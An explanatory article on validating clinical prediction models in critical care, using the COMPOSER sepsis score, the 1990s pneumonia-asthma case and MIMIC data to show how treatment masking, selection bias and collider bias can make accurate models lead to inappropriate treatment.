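# Validating machine-learning outputs in critical care: biased data, clinician review and inappropriate treatment

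## From patient records to a treatment decision

Machine learning in medicine means fitting a computer program to the records of past patients so that it can estimate something about a new one. Hospitals mostly use it in prediction models, which take in features (information about a patient, such as age or a blood test result) and give a probability or score for an outcome, such as death in hospital. Validating a model means checking that its outputs are accurate and that patients do better when clinicians act on them. Accuracy is easier to establish, but it does not guarantee that patients benefit.

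In 2024, 71% of the non-federal acute care hospitals that answered a national survey used predictive AI, up from 66% a year earlier, according to the US health department's technology-policy office (ASTP, 2025). ASTP found that about nine in ten of these hospitals used it to predict inpatients' risks or the course of their illness, and about four in ten used it to recommend treatments.

The tools in use in 2026 differ in what they give clinicians. Alerts, such as those from the Epic sepsis model, which comes with a widely used hospital record system, interrupt staff when a score passes a set level. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) gives the company's count of 731 hospitals using the current version. Risk scores grade patients but don't necessarily interrupt staff. In June 2026, Houston Methodist, a Texas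 hospital group, introduced a tool that screens inpatients for their risk of malnutrition (Pennic, 2026, *Houston Methodist Partners with HealthLeap to Launch AI-Driven Clinical Screening Platform*). Image readers work on scans. Raidium Read, a radiology viewer with built-in AI, arrived at Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida in July 2026 (Pennic, 2026, *Raidium Launches AI-Native Radiology Platform Across US Cancer Centers*).

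Treatment recommenders propose a drug or a dose. *Development Process of a Clinical Decision Support System for Empiric Antibiotic Therapies* (May 2026) concerns a system that helps clinicians choose antibiotics for sepsis before the laboratory has identified the microbe. Papareddy, Jessurun Lobo and colleagues (2025), in *Transforming sepsis management*, call treatment advice the least developed use of AI in sepsis care. Language models, which process and produce text, are often used first for paperwork. One at UC San Diego Health checks the charts of emergency patients with severe sepsis against a 63-step federal quality measure and prompts feedback to the treating team, often while the patient is still in the hospital. UC San Diego Health's *Study: Leveraging AI to Enhance How Physicians Approach Sepsis Care* (2026) reports that it improved compliance, though three of the researchers hold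 equity in a related start-up. Vaidya (2026), in *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*, covers a survey in which many doctors also reported consulting AI on their own initiative, some of them for clinical decisions.

### Why critical care is different

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure that occurs when the body's response to an infection goes out of control. Doctors treat it with antibiotics, fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure, and try to start early because it can worsen within hours. At least 1.7 million American adults develop sepsis each year and about 350,000 of them die, according to federal figures cited by UC San Diego Health.

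Doctors in critical care rarely have time to repeat a test when they doubt a risk score, whereas a doctor in an outpatient clinic can repeat it the next week. Papareddy and colleagues cite an estimate that mortality rises by 7.6% for every hour without proper treatment once a septic patient's blood pressure has dropped. The estimate comes from comparing patients treated sooner with patients treated later, who may have differed in other ways, but few clinicians would delay treatment to test it. The patients are also too ill to tolerate much error. A failed kidney may not recover, and a death that results from withdrawing life support is irreversible.

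### One score, from record to outcome

Two emergency departments at UC San Diego use a sepsis score named COMPOSER, and its developers have published enough for readers to trace an output from patient records to a treatment decision.

The chain starts with records. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, trained the model on more than 13,000 intensive care stays and 79,000 emergency visits. They took 40 variables from each. Thirty-four were vital signs and laboratory results, such as temperature and white cell count, and the other six were background facts, such as age and length of stay. The program updates these every hour. Where nobody has repeated a measurement, it carries the last value forward and multiplies it by a weight that shrinks with age:

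w = 2 / (1 + e^(α²δ/24))

Here δ is the number of hours since the measurement, and α is a number fitted for each variable during training. A fresh value has a weight of 1. With α = 1, its value at the start of training, a day-old value has a weight of about 0.54. Because the program has already centered each variable on the average patient, a lower weight moves an old result closer to the average.

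Each hour in the training data also needs a label, the outcome the model is trained to predict. Charts do not reliably mark the moment sepsis begins, so the team reconstructed it. Their definition required a blood culture, intravenous antibiotics for at least three days, and a rise of two points or more in the SOFA score, which grades the failure of six organ systems. The 2025 German *S3 guideline on sepsis* uses the same two-point rise for diagnosis. The label therefore depends on what doctors ordered as well as how ill the patient was.

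Training then adjusts the weights inside a neural network, a program built from layers of weighted sums, until its scores separate the hours before sepsis from other hours. COMPOSER also compares each new patient with stored training examples and returns "indeterminate" when the match is poor. It did so for roughly 20% of the hourly readings from patients without sepsis and 8% of those from patients with it.

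In live use, the software calculates a score every hour for the risk that sepsis will begin within the next four hours. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) set the score above which staff get an alert at a level meant to catch 80% of cases. In earlier testing at that level, 20.1% of alerts were correct. When a nurse opens the patient's chart, the alert appears with the main reasons for the score. The nurse can answer that infection is not suspected, that treatment is already under way, or that they will notify the doctor immediately. Nurses chose to notify the doctor for just over half of the alerts. The doctor then decides about cultures, antibiotics and fluids.

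In the five months after the launch in December 2022, 9.5% of patients with sepsis died in the hospital, compared with 11.4% (95% interval, 9.8% to 13.0%) in a statistical projection from the previous two years. Over the same period, 84.6% of patients received antibiotics on time, against a projected 82.8%. Boussina and colleagues did not randomize anyone, so another change that winter could account for some of the difference, and deaths fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals. They followed only patients who turned out to have sepsis and did not measure the effects of false alerts, such as extra antibiotics.

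### Measures of accuracy

In a hypothetical group of 100 emergency patients, five have sepsis, and a model issues alerts with the same sensitivity and positive predictive value as COMPOSER's.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| No sepsis | 16 | 79 | 95 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis who set off an alert, here 4 of 5, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis who do not set one off, here 79 of 95, or 83%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, here 4 of 20, or 20%. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) consider positive predictive value more relevant to clinicians than sensitivity, because a nurse looking at an alert does not yet know whether the patient has sepsis.

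Positive predictive value also depends on how common the disease is. If 30 of the 100 patients had sepsis and the sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, there would be 24 correct alerts and about 12 false ones, and the value would rise to 67%. Sepsis is usually much rarer than that. Wong and colleagues found it in 3.3% of 227,091 hospital encounters. The percentage of correct classifications is not a useful measure here, since the model in the table classifies 83 patients correctly and a program that never raised an alert would classify 95 correctly.

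AUROC does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. COMPOSER's AUROC was between 0.938 and 0.945 in emergency departments. Because AUROC depends only on how patients are ranked, dividing every score by 100 would not change it, though hardly any patients would still reach the threshold.

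Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed rates. Among patients to whom a well-calibrated model assigns a 20% risk, about 20 in 100 have the outcome. A model can rank patients well by risk and still be poorly calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues tested a model for ovarian tumors that had an AUROC of 0.91 and found 23% more cancers than it had predicted. Shashikumar and colleagues trained COMPOSER on batches in which half the hourly readings were septic, compared with about one in twenty in the emergency test data. Training of that kind usually pushes scores above real rates, so a score of 0.6 from such a model should not be read as a 60% chance.

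Choosing the threshold is a medical judgment about harms. In the ovarian case, a threshold of 10% means that surgeons accept up to nine needless extensive operations for each one that a patient with cancer needs. At that threshold the model flagged 578 of 894 women, 414 with cancer and 164 with benign tumors, and missed 20 cancers. Net benefit is the share of patients who are true positives minus the share who are false positives, with the false positives weighted by the odds of the threshold (here 1 to 9). The model's net benefit was 0.44. The same formula gives 0.43 for extensive surgery on all 894 women, so the model added little at this threshold. Net benefit also gives every correct detection equal value, whether or not the treatment would have helped that patient.

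### Predicting an outcome and predicting an effect

Most of the serious errors with these tools come from confusing two questions. A model fitted to past records estimates what will happen to a patient if clinicians go on treating such patients as they always have. Someone deciding on a treatment needs to know how much the treatment would change the outcome. For a patient with features x, that is

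effect = P(death | x, give the treatment) − P(death | x, withhold it)

where each term is the risk if clinicians made that choice for every patient with features x, whatever they would otherwise have done.

Ranking patients by their risk of death can produce the opposite order from ranking them by how much a treatment would help. Suppose a treatment would lower one patient's risk of dying from 60% to 58% and another's from 20% to 8%. If a hospital can treat only one of them and chooses by risk alone, it will treat the first patient, who benefits less.

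Van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues (2024) show in *From algorithms to action* how an accurate model can do harm. Their example is a model that predicts survival in advanced lung cancer from tumor growth rate. It correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumors, so a doctor might spare them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiation, so the doctor would be withholding it from the patients who would benefit most. Those patients would then die sooner, and a follow-up study would still find the model's predictions accurate.

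*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical rule for ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body. Under this rule, doctors offer ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. A stem-cell transplant recipient with failing lungs has a predicted chance of 9%, does not receive ECMO and dies. After some years of such decisions, developers retrain the model on the new records, and the prediction for such patients falls to 0%. Past treatment can also make predictions too optimistic. A pneumonia model rated patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals had treated them so intensively.

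Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025) argue in *Precision psychiatry* that prediction models are meant to estimate the probability of an outcome, and that calling every non-causal model futile or harmful is an overstatement. There is a reasonable case for treating patients according to their risk. British general practitioners use the QRISK score to decide whether to offer a statin, and the usual threshold is a 10% risk of cardiovascular disease over ten years. *Making predictions under interventions* explains that such rules rest on the common finding that people at higher risk gain more from treatment while its harms stay roughly fixed.

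The disagreement is about whether that finding holds for the treatment in question. It probably does for statins but not for ECMO, because some patients at very high risk are beyond help while others would do well with it. A sepsis alert is an intermediate case. If it only brings a doctor to the bedside, a good prediction may be enough, because the doctor still has to judge whether antibiotics would help. If staff treat the alert as an order for antibiotics, they need to know what effect the drugs would have. Van Amsterdam and colleagues would estimate that effect from randomized trials, or from records that contain every factor influencing both the choice of treatment and the outcome. Intensive care records seldom do, because doctors don't record much of what influences their decisions.

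### What an inappropriate intervention can be

The harm a tool can cause depends on the action attached to it. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a 2026 framework for clinicians, therefore first asks which decision a tool changes, and describes a tool with no linked action as rarely ready for practice. An output can lead to an inappropriate intervention in four ways, all of which can happen with a sepsis score.

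Staff may withhold a treatment the patient needs. In the table, this could happen to the one patient who has sepsis but no alert, if the lack of an alert reassures the team. Shashikumar and colleagues warn that a patient with few recent measurements and no obvious signs can get a low score because there is too little data.

Staff may also treat someone who does not need it. Sixteen patients in the table set off false alerts, and antibiotics for a person without a bacterial infection cause side effects and encourage resistant bacteria. In *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) reduced false alerts by adding a language model that searches the clinical notes when COMPOSER's score falls in an uncertain middle range. In 754 emergency visits, positive predictive value rose from 25.1% to 58.2%, while sensitivity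 stayed at 70.8%. Some of the remaining false alerts were still useful, since two clinicians on the study team reviewed 50 of them and agreed that 31 of the patients had a suspected bacterial infection at the time.

A third possibility is that an ill patient gets the wrong treatment. Heart failure and sepsis can both cause a fast pulse, breathlessness and low blood pressure. The standard fluid dose for septic shock is 30 milliliters per kilogram, or about two liters for a 70-kilogram adult, and that much fluid can build up in the lungs of a patient with heart failure.

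A false alert can prompt a needless blood culture. If bacteria from the skin contaminate the sample, the laboratory reports growth, and the doctor may start antibiotics and keep the patient in the hospital for several days. The chart then contains a culture and a course of antibiotics, two of the three things that COMPOSER's developers required before they labeled a past patient as septic.

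## How past treatment makes sick patients look low-risk

The pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk came from a project at the University of Pittsburgh in the mid-1990s. Pneumonia caused more than 900,000 hospital admissions in the United States in 1987 and cost over $3 billion, according to *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997). The researchers believed that many of these patients could recover safely at home, in more comfort and for less money, and they wanted a program to identify them before admission.

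Cooper and colleagues used data on 14,199 adults with pneumonia who stayed in 78 American hospitals between July 1987 and December 1988. They fitted eight kinds of model to 9,847 of the patients to predict death during the hospital stay, then tested the models on the other 4,352. Since everyone in the data was an inpatient, the models could only learn who died under hospital care, but the doctors wanted to know who would be safe at home. The researchers therefore stated an assumption that a patient with a very low probability of dying in the hospital would also have a very low probability of dying at home.

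One of the eight methods searched the data for if-then rules. A typical rule put patients younger than 23 in the low-risk group if the oxygen pressure in their blood was above a set level. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) reports that the project's clinicians would tolerate a death rate of about 1% among patients classified as low-risk. To meet that limit, the team made a death in the low-risk group count 30 times as heavily as a survivor in the high-risk group. The program then classified 1,521 of the 4,352 test patients as low-risk, and 15 of them died. It classified only 45% of test patients correctly because it put most of the survivors in the high-risk group, but a needless admission was a less serious mistake than a death in the low-risk group.

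### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) describes a rule learner that produced an unexpected rule: pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The doctors on the project regarded asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia, but they thought the pattern was probably real because most of these patients had probably gone straight into the hospital, or even into intensive care. People with asthma also tend to notice trouble with their breathing and seek help sooner.

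Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, state the intensive-care explanation as fact but do not report how many patients with asthma went to intensive care. The explanation is a plausible judgment by experienced doctors, but the project did not measure it.

The project's most accurate model was a neural network. On one dataset its AUROC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard method that adds up a weighted contribution from each feature. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) reports matching figures, but it used a different set of 2,287 patients and a broader label that included severe complications and emergencies needing intensive care. The gap probably exaggerates the network's advantage. Logistic regression reached 0.83 when trained on 1,200 patients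 and fell to 0.77 when trained on 1,601. On the 14,199 patients, Caruana and colleagues put the difference at only about 0.02.

The team nevertheless judged the network too risky for real patients and used logistic regression instead. They could have fixed the asthma problem, for example by retraining the network without asthma patients, but they worried that it might have learned similar patterns they couldn't see. Caruana and colleagues give the example of pregnant women, who might also get aggressive treatment for pneumonia and so appear to be at low risk. Logistic regression had learned the same pattern about asthma, but anyone could read the weight on that feature and change it.

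If the network's score had decided who was admitted, patients with asthma would have been more likely to go home with antibiotic tablets. Those sent home would have missed the hospital care that probably explained the low death rate among patients with asthma, and more of them would probably have died. The score, though accurate for the patients in the records, would have been wrong for patients whose care it changed. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) calls what such a model estimates a risk "under current care".

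In the 2005 study, the untested assumption affected about a third of the patients the network would have sent home. At the threshold that Cooper and colleagues examined, the network would have sent home 394 of 686 test patients, but 132 of those had been treated in the hospital, and nobody knows how they would have done at home. Five of the 394 (1.3%) had a bad outcome, compared with 1.8% of the 280 patients whom doctors had actually treated at home. Because the 1.3% includes patients who received hospital care, it doesn't show that the network's decisions would have been as safe as the doctors'. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and their estimate that such a model could save about $1.5 billion a year nationally assumes that the hospital patients would have had the same outcomes at home.

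Records of inpatients can still lead to a useful admission rule. Fine, Auble and colleagues (1997) used the same 14,199 patients in *A prediction rule to identify low-risk patients with community-acquired pneumonia* to derive a points score, now known as the Pneumonia Severity Index, and checked it on groups that included outpatients. Asthma does not affect the score. MSD Manuals' *Risk Stratification for Community-Acquired Pneumonia (the Pneumonia Severity Index)* still suggests home treatment for patients with up to 90 points, with extra care for those who are frail or isolated. Cooper and colleagues also cite a controlled trial of 1,743 pneumonia patients in which giving clinicians a mortality prediction reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients.

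Whether the asthma pattern is an error depends on what the model is for. Caruana points out that an insurer setting aside money for future care would want the pattern in the model, since patients with asthma did survive more often.

### Treatment masking

Treatment masking is the lowering of recorded risk in a group because that group was treated well. Epidemiologists would class it as a form of confounding by treatment. For patients with features x, let e(x) be the chance that doctors gave a treatment, r1(x) the risk of death if treated and r0(x) the risk if not. Then

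recorded risk = e(x)·r1(x) + (1 − e(x))·r0(x)

Suppose, using invented figures, that hospitals give intensive treatment to 95% of pneumonia patients with asthma, and that these patients' risk of death is 5% with the treatment and 30% without it. Their recorded death rate would be 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 30%, or 6.25%. In the real pneumonia data, about 11% of all patients died. The records would therefore show patients with asthma dying at little more than half the average rate, even though their untreated risk is nearly three times that average.

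The same invented group looks very different when hospitals treat a different share of it:

| Share treated | Recorded risk of death |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 50% | 17.5% |
| 80% | 10% |
| 95% | 6.25% |
| 100% | 5% |

The disease is biologically the same in every row. But once hospitals treat more than 76% of the group, its recorded risk falls below 11%, and a model will rank these patients as being at lower risk than average.

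Rearranging the formula gives the size of the error:

r0(x) − recorded risk = e(x)·(r0(x) − r1(x))

The error is the share of patients treated multiplied by the benefit of the treatment, which comes to 23.75 percentage points in the invented case. It can be small. *Predicting disease progression under a "treatment-naive" counterfactual scenario* (2026) estimated what would have happened if no patient had had surgery to remove the prostate, and updated a model that predicts the spread of prostate cancer for that scenario. The update improved the model's predictions only marginally. According to the paper, larger differences are likely where a treatment has a stronger link to the outcome. Intensive care is probably such a setting, because some patients there would die within days without ventilators or dialysis.

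Van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020) warn in *Prediction meets causal inference* that doctors who mistake the recorded risk for the risk without treatment will tend to undertreat. Their example is the British QRISK3 score for heart disease. Some people in its data started taking statins during follow-up, so a low score may partly reflect the drugs that similar people went on to take.

### Other patients who look safer than they are

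In 2015 Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 pneumonia patients, of whom 10.86% had died, and fitted a generalized additive model to 46 features. This type of model learns a separate curve for each feature and adds the curves together, so a person can look at each one. Theirs also included a few combinations of two features. Its AUROC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression. In the model, having asthma lowered a patient's predicted risk of death.

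The model had also learned that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lower the risk. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause, since these patients may get earlier and more aggressive care. Nobody noticed these patterns in the 1990s because the rule learner had not produced rules about those conditions, though Caruana believes the neural network had learned the patterns too.

Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, measured these effects in the same records after adjusting for the other features. The odds of death, meaning the number of deaths for each survivor, were more than 30% lower for patients with a history of chest pain, 20% lower with asthma and 18% lower with chronic lung disease. For a patient otherwise at the average risk of 10.9%, a 20% cut in the odds gives a predicted risk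 of about 8.9%. This modest shift could move patients near an admission threshold to the wrong side of it. The effects persisted when the team changed the type of model, as expected if the cause lies in the data.

Treatment may not be the whole explanation. In *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* (2021), a cohort study of 2,469 people with severe sepsis in intensive care, 21.6% of the 125 patients with stable asthma died within 28 days, compared with 34.4% of the 2,327 without asthma. Going straight to intensive care can't explain the difference, because all of these patients were there. However, the asthma group was small, and doctors may have admitted those patients when they were less ill.

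Something similar could have happened in the pneumonia data. If hospitals admitted people with asthma whose pneumonia was mild enough that other patients would have been sent home, the group's death rate would be low even if hospital treatment made no difference. The low death rate could reflect these admissions, effective treatment or both, and the inpatient records cannot show how much each contributed. The more it reflects treatment, the less safe it would be to use a score that sends patients with asthma home.

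### Round numbers in intensive care

Doctors often start a treatment when a laboratory value crosses a round number, which produces distinctive shapes in the curve of recorded risk. If every doctor follows the threshold strictly, e(x) is near 0 just below it and near 1 just above it, so the recorded risk switches from r0 to r1 between two patients who are almost equally ill. If the threshold is higher than it should be, the patients just below it run an avoidable risk and the curve drops suddenly where treatment begins. If doctors follow the threshold only loosely, the drop becomes a hump in which risk climbs, peaks and then declines as patients get sicker. Lengerich and colleagues saw these shapes in real records and then reproduced them in simulations.

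In the pneumonia records, the risk of death jumped as systolic blood pressure fell below 80 mm Hg. It also rose steeply as blood urea, a waste product that the kidneys clear, went from 30 to 40 milligrams per deciliter, then stayed flat up to 80. Patients whose creatinine, another such waste product, was above 5 milligrams per deciliter were more likely to survive, although a level that high indicates advanced kidney failure.

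The team then compared three versions of MIMIC, a public database of patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which they describe as spanning three decades of intensive care. The versions contain 24,509, 27,349 and 76,540 hospitalizations. Some of the odd shapes faded in the newer data. The risk of death rose sharply as urea went from 20 to 35 in the oldest version, but much less in the newer data. Jumps in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60 also smoothed out, but one at 80 remained.

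In all three versions of MIMIC, the risk of death increased quickly as sodium rose above the healthy range of 135 to 145 milliequivalents per liter, but started to fall at 150. Patients above 155 had a lower risk than patients at 145. The newest version also records treatments, and in it staff gave more water and electrolytes to patients whose sodium was about 150 or higher. Lengerich and colleagues conclude that hospitals treat severe sodium excess aggressively and undertreat the mild form.

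The creatinine pattern grew stronger over time. In the newest version, the risk of death peaks at 3 to 5 milligrams per deciliter and falls sharply at higher levels, while the use of continuous dialysis jumps at 3 and again at 6. The paper suggests that patients with moderately raised creatinine might benefit from wider use of continuous dialysis.

These treatment records make the intensive-care findings stronger than the asthma story, because care changes at about the same level as risk. They do not show that earlier dialysis would save lives. Patients on long-term dialysis can have very high creatinine without being acutely ill, and that alone could lower the right-hand end of the curve. The results also come from a single hospital, whose mix of patients may have changed between versions. Lengerich and colleagues say that prospective studies would be needed to establish cause and effect,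 and that some of the jumps may reflect sparse data.

A model trained on such records can be dangerous to use even if this question remains unsettled. Any accurate model fitted to MIMIC will assign a lower risk to patients with severely high sodium than to those with moderately high sodium. A hospital that used these predictions to allocate staff would draw them away from patients whose survival may depend on close attention. Lengerich and colleagues also worry that an automated protocol could aim for a very high creatinine level.

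### Why more records of the same kind do not help

A larger sample reduces random error but does not bring the recorded risk closer to the untreated risk. With 400 patients in the invented asthma group, a model would estimate the recorded risk at 6.25%, give or take about 2.4 percentage points. With a million patients, the margin would be about 0.05 points, but the estimate would still be around 6.25% and the untreated risk would still be 30%. In the 1997 study by Cooper and colleagues, the neural network's errors stopped falling noticeably after about 3,000 training patients, although more than 9,000 were available.

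Testing on patients held back from the same hospitals does not expose the problem, because those patients received the same care. A model that calls people with asthma low-risk will pass, and correcting it may slightly lower its measured accuracy. Deleting the asthma feature does not solve the problem either, according to Caruana, because other features, such as wheezing, can partly stand in for it.

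Training only on patients who did not have the treatment is also a flawed fix. Doctors had reasons for leaving those patients untreated, so they differ from the patients about whom a doctor still has to decide. Training only on treated patients has a similar flaw. van Geloven and colleagues (2024) cite a review of 58 studies of models for ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood. All 58 studies used only patients who had received ECMO, even though the main aim of 11 of them was to help doctors decide whether to start it.

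Estimating e(x) requires records of who received which treatment. On their own, these records can mislead in the opposite direction by making treatment look harmful, since doctors give more treatment to sicker patients. *Annotation-Assisted Learning of Treatment Policies From Multimodal Electronic Health Records* (2025) reports that, in one group of MIMIC patients, 16.4% of those given antibiotics died, compared with 11.0% of those not given them. The study attributes the difference to the severe infections that led doctors to prescribe the drugs. In a New Zealand model of heart disease that van Geloven and colleagues discuss, a woman's predicted five-year risk falls from 11% to 8% if the user changes her entry to say that she does not take blood pressure medicine, but this is not a reason for her to stop taking it.

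Adjusting for everything in the chart may still not be enough. *Confounder Detection via Treatment Intent* (2026) found that mechanical ventilation appeared to increase deaths in every database examined. The researchers call this a near-certain sign that something outside the structured data influenced both the choice to ventilate and the outcome. They searched the clinical notes for it, but even there, staff had documented important conditions such as fluid around the lungs for only a minority of patients.

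Estimating the untreated risk from ordinary records therefore requires assumptions about how doctors chose treatment, and van Geloven and colleagues (2020) list three. Exchangeability means that treated and untreated patients with the same recorded characteristics did not differ in any other way that affects the outcome. Consistency means that a patient's actual outcome is the one the model would assign to the care they received. Positivity means that every kind of patient had some chance of being treated and some chance of not being treated.

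If these conditions hold, several methods can recover r0, and Balcarcel and colleagues recommend them for intensive-care models when trial data are unavailable. One is inverse probability weighting, which counts each untreated patient 1/(1 − e) times. Among 1,000 patients in the invented asthma group, 50 went untreated and 15 of those died. Each of the 50 counts as 20 patients, so the estimate is 300 deaths in 1,000, which is the correct 30%. But the estimate comes from only 50 people, so chance alone could put it anywhere from about 17% to 43%. If hospitals had treated every patient with asthma, there would be no untreated patients to count, and the method could not give an estimate however many records were available.

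Randomizing treatment removes the need to guess how doctors chose it. In 1997, Cooper and colleagues considered randomly assigning patients to hospital or home, but rejected this as unethical because it would have sent some severely ill people home. They instead proposed giving the finished model to a random half of clinicians and comparing the outcomes of the two groups' patients. Van Geloven and colleagues point out that trials also tend to be small and to exclude many kinds of patient.

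A cheaper option is to combine the two kinds of evidence. Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021), in *Treatment Drop-in*, support a method that takes a treatment's effect from sources such as clinical trials and uses it to correct a model fitted to ordinary records. If a trial shows that treatment multiplies the risk of death by k, then in the simplest case

r0 = recorded risk / (1 − e(1 − k))

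In the invented group, k is 1/6, and the formula corrects the recorded 6.25% to 30%. The correction is sensitive to k when doctors treat nearly everyone. If the trial had enrolled patients who respond less well to treatment and had estimated k at 1/3, the formula would give 17%, and a doctor using it would still underestimate the danger of sending these patients home.

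## Patients and measurements missing from the data

Treatment masking distorts the outcomes of patients in the records. Other patients are missing from the records, and they usually differ from those included. Selection bias is the error that arises when the patients in the data differ systematically from those on whom staff will use the model.

A person has to reach a hospital to be included in a training dataset, and for many datasets a doctor has to admit them. Someone has to order the tests, and the outcome has to become known. Research databases often require the patient's consent as well. Some people are missed at every step, and the resulting bias is not always in the same direction.

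### From the community to the ward

People who put off care because of its cost, or because they can't take time off work, have less complete medical records. *Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance* (Zink, Luan and Chen, 2024) used data from All of Us, a US research program that links volunteers' survey answers to their health records. Of 134,513 participants, 42.9% had trouble affording care and 34.6% had delayed it in the previous year. Many illnesses that participants reported were missing from their charts, and for 29 of 37 conditions this was significantly more common among people with poor access to care. Among participants who said they had high blood pressure, it was missing from the charts of 47% of those with poor access and 41% of the rest.

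The team then trained a model on the charts to predict who would develop type 2 diabetes within two years. It identified 66.4% of new cases among people with good access to care but only 57.0% among those who had delayed care. AUROC did not differ significantly between the groups, so checking it alone would not have revealed the problem. When the team added self-reported illnesses, sensitivity among people who struggled to afford care rose from 58.2% to 69.4%, which suggests that missing diagnoses caused much of the gap. Even these sensitivities may be too high, because a new case counted only if it appeared in a chart, and people who rarely see a clinician can have diabetes that is not recorded in any chart.

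Hospital admission can create an association between conditions that are unrelated in the general population. Suppose that 10% of 10,000 people have heart disease, 10% have a serious infection, and neither condition affects the chance of having the other. A hospital that admits everyone with at least one of them will have 1,900 patients: 900 with heart disease only, 900 with an infection only and 100 with both. Only 10% of the patients with heart disease have an infection, but all of the patients without heart disease have one, because they would not otherwise have been admitted. A model trained on these patients would wrongly associate heart disease with a lower risk of infection.

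Epidemiologists call this collider bias because two causes share an effect, here admission. It is one proposed explanation for the "obesity paradox". *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale* describes this paradox, in which obesity is associated with higher mortality in the general population but often with lower mortality among older or chronically ill people.

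In *Application of information from external data to correct for collider bias*, Learoyd, Nicholas and colleagues (2024) studied inpatients at Guy's and St Thomas', a London hospital group, during the Covid-19 pandemic. In the first wave, Black patients appeared to have a 42% lower risk of death than White patients. After adjustment for age, other illnesses and deprivation, their risk still appeared 37% lower. Studies of less restricted populations had not found this lower risk.

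Black people likely caught Covid-19 more often than White people and so went into the hospital more often, including with infections they would survive. In national figures for one wave of the pandemic, 0.238% of Black adults who did not die of Covid-19 had been in the hospital with it, compared with 0.126% of White adults. The extra survivors lowered the death rate among Black inpatients. A clinic that used that rate to decide whom to send to the hospital would underestimate the danger to Black patients.

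### Tests, outcomes and consent

Doctors test some patients and not others, so a dataset limited to tested patients reflects their reasons for testing. *Leveraging electronic health record data to evidence collider stratification bias* (Ueland, Basnet and colleagues, 2026) used records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center to examine tears of the rotator cuff, a group of tendons in the shoulder. It compared results with and without requiring comparison patients to have had a scan, which is a good way to confirm that a tendon is intact. Type 1 diabetes was associated with 78% higher odds of a tear without the requirement and 25% lower odds with it.

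Doctors scan painful shoulders, and Ueland and colleagues argue that diabetes is associated with painful shoulder conditions other than tears. In their data, 4% of comparison patients with scans had type 1 diabetes, compared with 1% of those selected without requiring a scan and about 1% of Americans. The 78% figure may be too high because staff had fewer chances to record diabetes in the comparison patients selected without requiring a scan. Those patients had used the medical center on an average of about 11 days, compared with 28 or more for patients with tears.

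For many diseases, a patient has a label only if a doctor ordered a test. Suppose doctors test 200 of 1,000 patients and find the disease in 60. A model trained only on the tested patients will give an average risk of 30%, while one that also counts the untested patients as healthy will give 6%. If a survey shows that 10% of such patients have the disease, then 40 of the 800 untested patients (5%) must have it too.

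*Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing* (2023) uses a known disease rate to limit what a model can infer about untested patients. The rate fixes their average risk but does not show which of them are ill, so the method also assumes that doctors choose whom to test based on risk and deviate from this only according to a limited set of features. In a cancer case study, the model's inferred risks predicted diagnoses.

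Testing also varies by race. Ellenbogen, Weygandt and colleagues (2024), in *Race and Ethnicity and Diagnostic Testing for Common Conditions*, analyzed 3.68 million emergency visits that ended in discharge with a diagnosis such as chest pain or fainting. Black patients had lower odds of getting related tests than White patients. Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, warn that such differences may bias models that learn from test results. The size and direction of the error depend on why testing differs. If Black patients did not get tests they needed, a model that counts untested people as healthy will underestimate their risk. Ellenbogen and colleagues suggest that White patients may instead have been tested too much. If most of the extra tests came back normal, the labels would hardly change.

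In intensive care, a treatment decision can make it impossible to know whether a patient would have recovered. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, studied 2,497 people who did not respond to speech after resuscitation from cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, nobody knows whether they would have regained consciousness, because doctors withdrew life support or another fatal event, such as organ failure, intervened. Of the other 1,068, 68% recovered. From the records alone, the recovery rate for the whole group with continued treatment could be anywhere from 29%, if none of the 1,429 would have recovered, to 86%, if all of them would have.

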